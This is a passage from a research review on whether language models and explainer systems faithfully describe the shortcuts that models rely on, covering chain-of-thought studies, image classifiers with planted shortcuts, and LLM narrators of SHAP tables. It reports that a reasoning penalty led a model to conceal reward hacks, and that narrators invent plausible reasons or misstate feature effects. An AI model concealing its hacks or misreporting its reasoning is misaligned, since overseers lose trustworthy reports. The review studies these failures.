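Two other studies test whether the written reasons affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the chain-of-thought steps that affected the answer in 100 examples, with and without a cue. The cue changed the model's answer in 58 examples, matched its original answer in 37, and conflicted with that answer without changing it in 5. With the cue, the model still wrote out reasoning, but far fewer steps affected the answer, even where the cue matched the original answer.

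*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts. Excluding the closing statement of what the answer was based on, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If a model gives the same argument before both "yes" and "no", that argument can hardly be what decided between them. Both results make it more likely that a plausible chain of thought sometimes has no effect on the answer, though neither measures how often the stated reasons are false.

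### What a penalty on written reasoning did

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty made the model's score depend on what it wrote about its shortcuts.

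*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the following figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent and 89 mentioned. If hacks increased in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its hacks, although it used far fewer of the telltale words.

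In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though the run was small and not part of any production model. The figures also show only how often the model mentioned hacking, not whether it invented other reasons for its solutions.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded only the outcome and didn't penalize the reasoning. Young reports that models trained in settings that rewarded a hack learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

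An explainer scored on how acceptable its explanations sound can be penalized for mentioning a shortcut, much as the model in Google's training run was. For example, a customer might rate "the classifier uses the surrounding water" below "the classifier recognizes the shape of the hull". The pressure to omit shortcuts might be worse for an outside explainer. A model that explains itself can also avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, but an outside explainer can't change the subject model, so it can only improve its score by changing its words.

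### Stated reasons and computed attributions on financial data

The inserted-cue experiments test whether a model names a cue, while two studies of financial data test whether a model correctly describes how it uses an ordinary input, such as income or debt. Both studies require the model to give an answer about every feature, so they count false reasons rather than omissions.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small language models estimate the probability of a company's bankruptcy, a loan's repayment and the expiry of a financial professional's license. They then computed attributions with SHAP, which adds a model's input features in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. They labeled a feature's effect positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below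 −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

Separately, they gave each model the name of a feature and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral, with or without a short reason. Random guessing would match the SHAP label a third of the time. The table shows the average agreement across the three tasks.

| Model | Label only | Label with a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
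| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Across all features and models, the labels matched in 69 of 188 cases when the models weren't asked for a reason and in 78 of 188 when they were. Asking for reasons didn't make the labels worse, but even then the models were right only 41% of the time.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that feature names influence the stated reasons. A model can infer a sensible direction from words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" alone, because their financial meaning is obvious. In two examples, the models called their most important bankruptcy feature positive although its SHAP values were strongly negative. This fits the prior-odds argument, since a model with no evidence about its own behavior can only rely on prior expectations. AlMarri and colleagues propose replacing the names with neutral codes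 to reduce their influence.

The design leaves room for doubt because the models saw only a feature's name when they stated its effect, not the case or their own prediction. The question therefore tested their general beliefs more than their ability to explain a decision. The models were also poor classifiers. Llama's average score was 0.526, where 0.5 is chance, and if a model is nearly guessing, its attributions may have little clear direction to describe.

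A companion study of about 396,000 loan records, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), found less of a mismatch. It compared three models' statements about two features, the lender's credit grade and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, with the models' SHAP values for those features. Most of the statements matched, but Gemma's statement about the debt ratio did not. It described a higher ratio as making repayment less likely, which is what a banker would expect, while the SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised the model's estimate of the likelihood of repayment.

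Of the examples in these two studies, Gemma's statement comes closest to making a defect look like good judgment. It gives debt a sensible role, while the model appears to use debt the wrong way round. But this is a single mismatch, and it involves a feature that lenders can legitimately consider. The statement therefore hides an error in how the model uses a core feature rather than reliance on a shortcut.

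### From self-explanation to outside explainers

These rates don't carry over directly to an explainer that describes another model. A model explaining itself has the cue in its prompt in plain words, but it may have no way to identify which part of the prompt influenced its answer. An outside explainer often receives that information, as an attribution map or the result of a contrast test, but the cue may appear only as a bright patch in the corner of a picture that the explainer has to identify.

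A model explaining its own answer also has different incentives from an outside explainer. Its chain of thought has to produce the answer as well as account for it, and if it mentions a stolen answer key, it is reporting its own misconduct, which its training may have discouraged. An outside explainer reports on another model's shortcuts and might disclose them more readily, unless its developer rewards it for reassuring explanations. An explainer that receives computed attributions is also told which way a feature pushed the output, whereas the models in the financial studies had to guess the direction from the feature's name.

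## Image classifiers with known shortcuts

Image classifiers are good for testing outside explainers because researchers can plant a shortcut in the training pictures and then verify that the classifier relies on it. In the older experiments, the explanation was a heatmap or a list that people had to interpret.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known demonstration, from 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They were testing LIME, a method they had developed that hides patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes and highlights the patches that mattered most.

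In an experiment with LIME, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten answers from a classifier that labeled images as huskies or wolves. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

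This is a large effect, but at least one of the three students who still trusted the classifier had noticed the snow, since only two students failed to mention it. That student may have thought snow was a reasonable way to recognize a wolf, which would be a rationalization, but the counts don't show the student's reasons.

The shortcut was also easy to spot, because snow covers much of a picture and is easy to name, and the two wrong answers already suggested it.

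### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine a harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, and they ask whether explanations could alert her.

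The classifiers had to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognize ten breeds of dog. Three shortcuts were planted in the images: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut was paired with a single class. The tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To verify that a classifier relied on a shortcut, they defined a spurious score:

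score = P(the classifier answers j once the shortcut is added | it did not answer j before)

Here j is the class associated with the shortcut, and the original images don't contain the shortcut. Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to other age groups. If adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for more than 850 of them, its score is above 0.85 and it counts as a spurious model. A normal model has to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. The score doesn't use any explanation, so it gives an independent standard for checking the explainers.

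The researchers then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it in three ways:

- **Known signal:** They compared the spurious model's heatmap for a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
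- **Unknown signal:** They compared the two models' heatmaps for an ordinary picture without a tag. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's heatmap then looks just like a normal one.
- **False alarm:** They compared the two models' heatmaps for a tagged picture. A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the tag too.

The table gives the results for bone age with four attribution methods.

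| | Known: tag | Known: blur | Unknown: tag | Unknown: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps generally highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but showed the blur poorly. They also highlighted the tag for normal models. When Adebayo and colleagues compared normal models' heatmaps with the ideal tag-only heatmap, the similarity was 0.46–0.61. An explainer that described such a heatmap accurately would therefore report a shortcut the model doesn't have. Guided backpropagation was the best method for finding a known tag and the worst for false alarms. One likely reason is that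 such methods are known to be insensitive to what a network's upper layers have learned.

The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the methods, so the two models' heatmaps did differ on untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the heatmaps gave no indication of the tag. This makes sense for an engineer with only one model, who has no normal heatmap to compare with and no tag in the picture to notice. But interpreting a similarity of 0.37 would also require knowing how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are.

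Concept activation measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, which a user defines by supplying example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it struggled with the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, the spurious and normal models looked alike, so the method can confirm a shortcut only if the user already suspects it. The researchers also tried proposing concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

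The third kind of explanation lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer. A common measure of such a list is the share of its pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This share rose when the model relied on a shortcut, presumably because a tagged test picture brings up other tagged pictures, which all belong to one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure could give "illusory confidence" in a spurious model. An explainer that used it as evidence would describe the defective model as the more sensible one.

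### What 200 readers made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations for a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

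| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept activation led participants to reject the spurious model, and it did so only with a warning. The researchers limit this conclusion to visible signals.

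Among people who received no warning, all three explanation methods lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Influential training pictures also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Heatmaps and concept activation did not, which suggests that they conveyed at least a little about the defect. One-point differences deserve caution, though, because among people who received a warning but no explanation, the spurious model had a higher median rating than the normal one.

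Participants also had to give a reason for their rating. These reasons could have shown whether anyone noticed the tag and then excused it, but Adebayo and colleagues published only the ratings. A participant could have given a 3 because they saw nothing odd or because they saw the tag and considered it harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that readers fail to reject defective models, but it doesn't show whether they rationalize the defects.

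### Information that people cannot see

Later that year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It replaced the human reader with a detector, a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a shortcut.

For each planted shortcut, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on labeled explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy on the test models is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

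The score has a basis in information theory. If the detector is as good as it can be, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations of spurious models, explanations of normal models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If shortcuts leave no trace in the explanations, D is 0 and the detector can only guess. Real detectors rarely came close enough to the ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

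The tests used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut. The table shows the range of scores across the three shortcuts.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images that didn't contain it and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person could have used to detect the shortcut.

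They also criticize the similarity measures in the earlier study. On a toy task, an artificial heatmap of pure noise received a known-signal score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. Because the measure hardly distinguishes the two, it can't establish much about whether heatmaps are useful, at least on pictures this simple.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "unknown" differently. Adebayo and colleagues call a shortcut unknown when the reader of the explanation doesn't suspect it. In the other paper, the models were new to the detector, but it had learned from 140 others, half of which had the same shortcut. A harder test would train the detector on models that rely on squares and test it on models that rely on stripes.

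A language model given one heatmap and nothing to compare it with is in much the same position as the participants who received no warning. If it doesn't mention the tag, that counts as a miss. The detector's success suggests that in some of these misses, the heatmap contained the evidence and the language model overlooked it. Developers could perhaps train a model to read heatmaps better, but they would need many classifiers with verified shortcuts to train it on.

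### Bias reports from a language model

Newer systems put the explanation into words themselves. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe one that needs the classifier but none of its training pictures. It works as follows:

1. BERT, a small language model, fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". A trainable vector steers its choice of words.
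2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture from the sentence.
3. The subject classifier scores the picture for the target class. DEXTER adjusts the vector to raise that score and repeats the process, for up to 5,000 steps.
4. GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence caption for each of 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class.
5. Another instance of GPT-4o mini reads the captions, without the pictures, and writes a report. Its instructions require it to end by saying whether the class is biased, and why.

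The report writer's only information about the classifier therefore comes from descriptions of pictures that the classifier accepted, with no contrast cases. The writer must still give a verdict, so it can't stop at a neutral description.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that decide whether a face belongs to someone aged 20–29 or 50–59. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data they had deliberately skewed to include too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Their appendix includes the conclusions of all four reports.

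| Training data | Age group | Verdict | Gender in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed | 20–29 | "may exhibit some bias" | A "slight focus" on men is the last of three concerns |
| Balanced | 20–29 | No significant bias | Gender representation is diverse |
| Skewed | 50–59 | Biased | Women predominate, in a point shared with ethnicity |
| Balanced | 50–59 | Not inherently biased | Not mentioned |

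By this count, DEXTER flagged the planted skew both times and never raised a false alarm about gender. None of the reports presents the skew as sensible. This is direct evidence against the suspicion that explainers present defects as sensible, but it comes from only four reports by one system. The task also favored DEXTER, because the prompt asked about bias, and gender imbalance is probably one of the first answers a language model would give when asked about bias in pictures of faces.

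The flag for the younger group is also weak. The report puts skin tone and idealized facial features ahead of gender, so an engineer might well have investigated those first. The caption prompt may have contributed, because it asked for people's ethnicity and age features but did not mention gender. Nobody tested whether the classifier relied on skin tone, so these extra concerns could be real discoveries or false alarms.

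The published scores don't show how often DEXTER flags a defect. One hundred crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how accurately the reports identified the presence or absence of a gender bias, but they already knew from the question whether the researchers had introduced one. The reports on the skewed classifier averaged 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced one 3.89 and 3.88. The report with the highest human score mentioned men last and most tentatively, but raters who already knew about the bias could find it in a hedged sentence that an uninformed reader might skip.

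### Dog sleds without a sled

The face classifiers had a planted defect. For defects that a classifier picked up by itself, DEXTER's developers used labels from *Salient ImageNet*, where crowd workers marked each class's five most important internal features as core or spurious. In 15 classes, including dog sled, ski, snorkel, seat belt and hockey puck, all five were marked spurious. Those classes account for 75 of the 160 spurious class-feature pairs in the collection.

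None of the five dog sled features includes a sled. DEXTER's report on the class listed snowy landscapes, interaction between people and animals, and specific dog breeds. It is debatable whether these are defects. Under the crowd workers' rule, the dogs are spurious because they are a separate object, but dog sleds without dogs are rare. On the other hand, a classifier that doesn't use the sled would presumably also label a team of huskies resting in the snow as "dog sled".

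To check that the reports didn't contain invented cues, Carnemolla and colleagues extracted the cues from the reports on 30 classes and added them to the image generator's prompt. On average, the classifier recognized the intended class in 64.7% of the pictures generated from the plain prompt "a picture of a …" and in 81.1% of those generated with the cues. The rate rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for 7 and fell for 3. For the hockey puck, it rose from 0% to 79% when they added ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations to the prompt. For the rifle, it fell from 85% to 68% when they added people in dark clothing, among other cues, which the researchers regard as the one clear sign of a confabulation.

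These results suggest that most reports named cues that matter, but they don't show that the cues are spurious, because the prompts still asked for the object. "A picture of a puck" is ambiguous, and adding ice hockey may have helped the generator draw the right kind of puck. A prompt for a hockey game with no puck would separate the two explanations. *Spurious Features Everywhere* uses the same kind of test to identify harmful cues.

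DEXTER also labeled several classes as biased or unbiased in four classifiers. It labeled "lion" unbiased in all four, "baseball player" biased in all four, and "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet50 but not in a version trained to be more robust. For the robust version, these three results match labels from crowd workers, which mark the top five features of lion and jeep as core and those of baseball player as spurious. But DEXTER and the crowd workers may have been judging different things. The baseball report listed female athletes and softball as cues, which suggests that it was at least partly about who appeared in the pictures, while the crowd workers only judged whether a highlighted region was part of the player.

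### What plain words can reveal

DEXTER can also return single words without a report. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually gives away the answer, it found these words for the two classes:

- **landbird:** fence, woods, jungle, backyard
- **waterbird:** seas, sea, lake, harbor

None of the words names a bird or a bird part. Nothing in the list is marked as a fault, but anyone who knows that the task is to recognize birds can see the problem.

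Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training pictures into groups, such as landbirds on water, and retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.0%. With human labels for the groups, the same retraining method reached 89.9% on the worst group. So a description that doesn't say whether a feature is spurious can be enough to repair a defect, if the reader knows what the classifier is for. This supports counting such descriptions separately from flags and rationalizations.

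*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also produces short labels for units inside a classifier. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, usually for ten rounds. It is not given the class that the unit helps to recognize.

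A comparison of LINE's labels with DEXTER's covered 30 *Salient ImageNet* features, half of them core and half spurious. All five features for "seat belt" are spurious.

| Feature | DEXTER's label | LINE's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1010 | leg | scooter mower |
| 108 | face | eye coverings |
| 116 | field | car mirror |
| 1493 | railway | car mirror |
| 50 | park | car mirror |

Neither system judges whether a feature is spurious, so none of these labels is a flag or a rationalization. But the choice of noun can still influence the reader. "Car mirror" and "railway" describe the same feature, yet "car mirror" sounds like reasonable context for a seat belt, since both are found in cars, while "railway" sounds like an error. A narrator that received only one of these labels could easily reach the opposite conclusion from a narrator that received the other.

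There is little sign that LINE chose its labels because they made sense. It labeled one of the core features for "jeep" as "european fire salamander" and one for "daisy" as "ground beetle". An explainer with a strong preference for coherent stories would be unlikely to choose those labels, although LINE didn't have the class name to build a story around. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that the two systems' labels align strongly for the core classes. That seems overstated, because even counting near-synonyms such as "pistol" and "revolver", the systems agree on only about 6 of the 15 core features. They agree on none of the 15 spurious ones. The comparison covers only six classes, but it may mean that spurious features are harder to name. If so, explainers would be less reliable exactly where a model has a defect.

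MAIA, an earlier system that Shaham and colleagues built in 2024, is a language model agent that can run its own contrast tests, selecting, generating and editing pictures while it studies a unit. In one experiment, a classifier had learned four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its usual background. MAIA looked for units that responded to a breed wherever the dog was, and a classifier restricted to those units did better when the backgrounds changed. An explainer can therefore separate core units from spurious ones when instructed to look for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how MAIA would have described the background units without that instruction.

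### Who decides what is plausible

Counting rationalizations requires first deciding which cues are appropriate. Canizales and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the behavior in question. They used these labels to judge their explanations, which are minimal sets of concepts that preserve a classifier's answer.

Each concept in a set also has a sign, which is positive if the concept is present in the classifier's internal activity and negative if the activity points away from it. An explanation counts as fully plausible if Gemini judged every positive concept relevant and every negative one irrelevant, fully implausible if it judged the reverse, and partially plausible if its judgments were mixed.

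Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a substantial share were mixed. CLIP had the highest share of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet, and VGG had the lowest. Canizales and colleagues caution that VGG's result may come from their method, which translates each classifier's internal activity into CLIP's before looking for concepts. Some of the stranger explanations might also come from the method. For example, the concept "fairy" was enough for CLIP to recognize a satellite picture of annual crops.

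The researchers regard water in ship pictures as spurious, but the plausibility counts depend on Gemini's ratings. They give boat, sausage, wreck and sea as an example of an explanation with irrelevant concepts. "Sausage" alone is enough to put it in that category, so the example doesn't show how Gemini rated "sea". Assuming boat and wreck are relevant, three quarters of the concepts are valid if "sea" counts as relevant, and half are if it doesn't.

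The rating matters even more for short explanations, which also tended to apply to the most pictures. The single concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the classifier's answer for some ships, as "forest" was for some deer. The ship explanation is fully plausible if the judge considers a harbor relevant to ships, and fully implausible otherwise. A photo archive using this classifier could reasonably accept the lenient rating, but a shipyard using it on vessels in dry dock would need the strict one.

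## Stories written from tables of feature importance

Lenders, schools and hospitals often make predictions from rows of data instead of pictures. To explain a prediction, a program calculates how much each feature contributed to it, and a language model (the narrator) turns the resulting table into a few paragraphs for an applicant or an employee. The narrator can't easily overlook a spurious feature, because the table lists it by name. But developers often tell the narrator to give a reason for every feature, even if there is no good reason.

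### From a prediction to a table

The contributions are usually SHAP values, as in the studies of financial data. SHAP averages over all the orders in which a program can add the features, because a feature's effect can depend on which ones came before it:

SHAP value of feature i = average over all orders of (output with i and the features before it − output with only the features before it)

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 35%. SHAP starts from the average estimate, which is 20%. For one applicant, the model estimates 30% from only her debt-to-income ratio, 26% from only the version of her application form, and 40% from both. When debt comes first, it adds 10 points and the form adds another 10. When the form comes first, it adds 6 and debt adds 14. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two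 orders, which gives 12 points for debt and 8 for the form. Added to the starting 20%, these give the 40% estimate.

| Feature | This applicant | Most applicants | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41% | About 28% | +12 points |
| Form version | 2 | 1 | +8 points |

The form version is an artifact. The lender used version 2 only during a recession, when more borrowers defaulted, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of risk. The lender now gives version 2 to anyone who applies by phone. The form version changes the outcome for this applicant, because her debt alone would have left her at 30%, below the cutoff. The table doesn't show the problem, because SHAP measures how much the model used the form version, not whether it should have.

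### The reason in the story

The prompt in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) is typical. It gives the narrator the four most important features and requires a coherent story of about ten sentences, without tables or lists. The story must convey each feature's importance and direction, and suggest why the feature could have contributed that way. The paper's sample story, about a football award, includes the unrequested comment that the effect of scoring goals was "logical".

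For the loan applicant, a narrator following these instructions might write:

> The model estimates a 40% chance of default. The main reason is your debt, which is well above average and leaves less of your income for repayments. Your use of version 2 of the form also raised the estimate, since this version collects less detail and leaves more uncertainty about your finances.

Every number and direction matches the table, but the narrator invented the reason for the form version's effect. This is a rationalization, and if the two versions contain the same questions, it is also a confabulation. A plain description would stop after "raised the estimate". A flag would read, "The form version has no bearing on repayment, so the lender should check the model before relying on this estimate."

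Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check stories with a second language model, which extracts four things for each feature:

- **Rank:** how important the feature is compared with the others.
- **Sign:** whether it raised or lowered the output.
- **Value:** the applicant's own figure.
- **Assumption:** the general knowledge that the narrator offers as a reason, in one sentence.

A program can check the rank, sign and value in a story against the table. It can't check the assumption about why a feature matters, because the table doesn't give reasons. In the loan story, the assumption is that a form with less detail leaves more uncertainty. Rationalizations would appear in these assumptions, so a story can contain a rationalization and still match the table exactly.

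*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) also grades stories automatically, scoring them on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. None of these criteria rewards a narrator for questioning an odd feature, and conciseness can penalize it. A story gets 4 points for conciseness if it stays within a set number of words per feature and 0 if it reaches twice that number, with the score falling linearly in between. If the limit is 15 words per feature, a 30-word story about two features gets 4 points. Adding the 20-word flag above would reduce its score to 1.3.

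The grader can also reject a correct report of an odd feature. One model treated broad gills and a lack of odor as signs that a mushroom was poisonous. The narrator reported this correctly, but the grader marked the story as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the grader was being cautious about poisonous mushrooms. It may also have relied on general knowledge instead of the table, since these two features count as signs of safety in a sample story from the same collection. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding low-scoring stories from users, which would have hidden this accurate account of odd features.

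### Tables that make no sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give the example of a table that wrongly makes exercise look bad for health. A narrator that has to explain this table must search for a reason. To detect such reasons, they tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here each p is the probability the model gives to the next word or word fragment, and N is the number of words and fragments. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The measure also worked when the researchers rewrote 47 real assumptions to make them unreasonable, because perplexity fell for only five.

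They then gave narrators deliberately wrong tables. For 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and student grades, they reversed the order of the four most important features and flipped every sign. Scoring goals, for instance, appeared to reduce a team's chance of winning the award. Four language models wrote stories from these tables. The researchers ran the experiment four times, and the ranges below cover those runs.

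| Narrator | Signs reversed, normal table | Signs reversed, flipped table | Change in perplexity of assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 29–31% | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 31% | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2% | 24–27% | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large | 0–2% | 15–18% | −16 to −4 |

When given flipped tables, the narrators often changed the direction of a feature's effect back to the sensible one. In the student data, they did this most for the number of classes a student had already failed, perhaps because it is hard to explain why failing would help. If a flipped table had accurately described a defective model, this confabulation would have misstated how the model used the feature and made the model look more sensible than it was.

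In the other 69–85% of cases, the narrators kept the flipped direction, and their instructions still required a reason. Rationalizations are most likely in these cases, but perplexity was little help in finding them. It fell for two of the narrators and did not change consistently for the other two. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the narrators were probably making their reasons sound as plausible as possible. If so, perplexity can detect only implausible rationalizations and would miss the one about the form version.

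The experiment shows that narrators misreport nonsensical tables. It doesn't provide a flagging rate or a rationalization rate, because it didn't include a count of the stories in which the narrator objected to a flipped feature or called it odd.

Some developers give the narrator outside knowledge to compare with the table. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system whose narrator also receives clinical notes and a medical knowledge base that includes the direction in which each measurement should point. This knowledge could help a narrator notice that a feature points the wrong way. But it also provides more material for a convincing medical reason, so it could either reduce or increase rationalization.

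### Odd features in real tables

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used accurate SHAP tables, some of which contained features that pointed in surprising directions. The study took 400 people from four public datasets whom a classifier had marked for an unfavorable decision, such as refusing them a loan or a promotion. Five language models explained each decision to the person, using the three most important features.

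Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1, 89.7% for Mistral Large, 76.2% for Ministral 14B and 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini. In 86% of the errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the table.

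In one dataset, for example, having only one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. As with the flipped tables, the narrator replaced the model's behavior with what a reader would expect.

The narrators also invented reasons for decisions that the table didn't seem to support. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed toward passing. Such students could still be assigned to these classes partly because the cutoff was only a 10% risk of failing. But Ministral and Mistral Large presented favorable features as risks. Their explanations to students who had never failed a class cited past challenges in the students' records. This supports the claim that explainers tend to produce coherent stories, although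 here the stories justified a decision and not a spurious feature.

The larger models made far fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed about 3% of the favorable features, compared with 51–59% for the two small models. Stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 are now available, and they may well be more faithful still. But a narrator can report an odd feature faithfully without questioning it.

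In one of Claude's loan stories, a credit history labeled "critical" counted in the applicant's favor. The narrator reported this correctly and presented it as good news, adding that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same kind of history. An auditor would want to know why a critical history helps, since someone may have mislabeled the category. The narrator's reason can't settle this because it is circular, as the "approved borrowers" are the people the same classifier approved. Telling the applicant in the earlier example that most approved borrowers used version 1 of the form would be equally true and equally uninformative.

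The story falls somewhere between a plain description and a rationalization, because it doesn't present a critical history as a sound reason to lend. It clearly doesn't flag the feature as a possible artifact. The prompt probably discouraged such flags by telling narrators not to discuss the model's internals or training, where the explanation for an artifact usually lies. Van den Bulck and colleagues also didn't count objections.

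### Whether readers would object

Defenders of these systems can reply that the narrator doesn't need to judge anything. A faithful story mentions the form version, so a loan officer who reads it can object, whatever reason the story gives for using that feature. Few loan officers would learn as much from a table of SHAP values. Seeing a cue can make people doubt a model, as it did for most of the students who saw the snow behind the huskies. But their explanation was a highlighted picture, with no argument for why snow might be a good cue.

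The best-known study of how readers respond to stories is XAIstories, by Martens and colleagues (2025). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users in that study found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The figure was 90% for counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have altered the decision. The SHAP stories also tended to improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but not their agreement with its decisions. Better understanding should help readers object to a bad feature, though a more convincing story could make them less inclined to do so.

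Marusich and colleagues tested decisions directly by asking 320 people to predict the outcomes of 20 cases each. The cases came from one of two datasets, and participants predicted either whether a student would pass or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67–76% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

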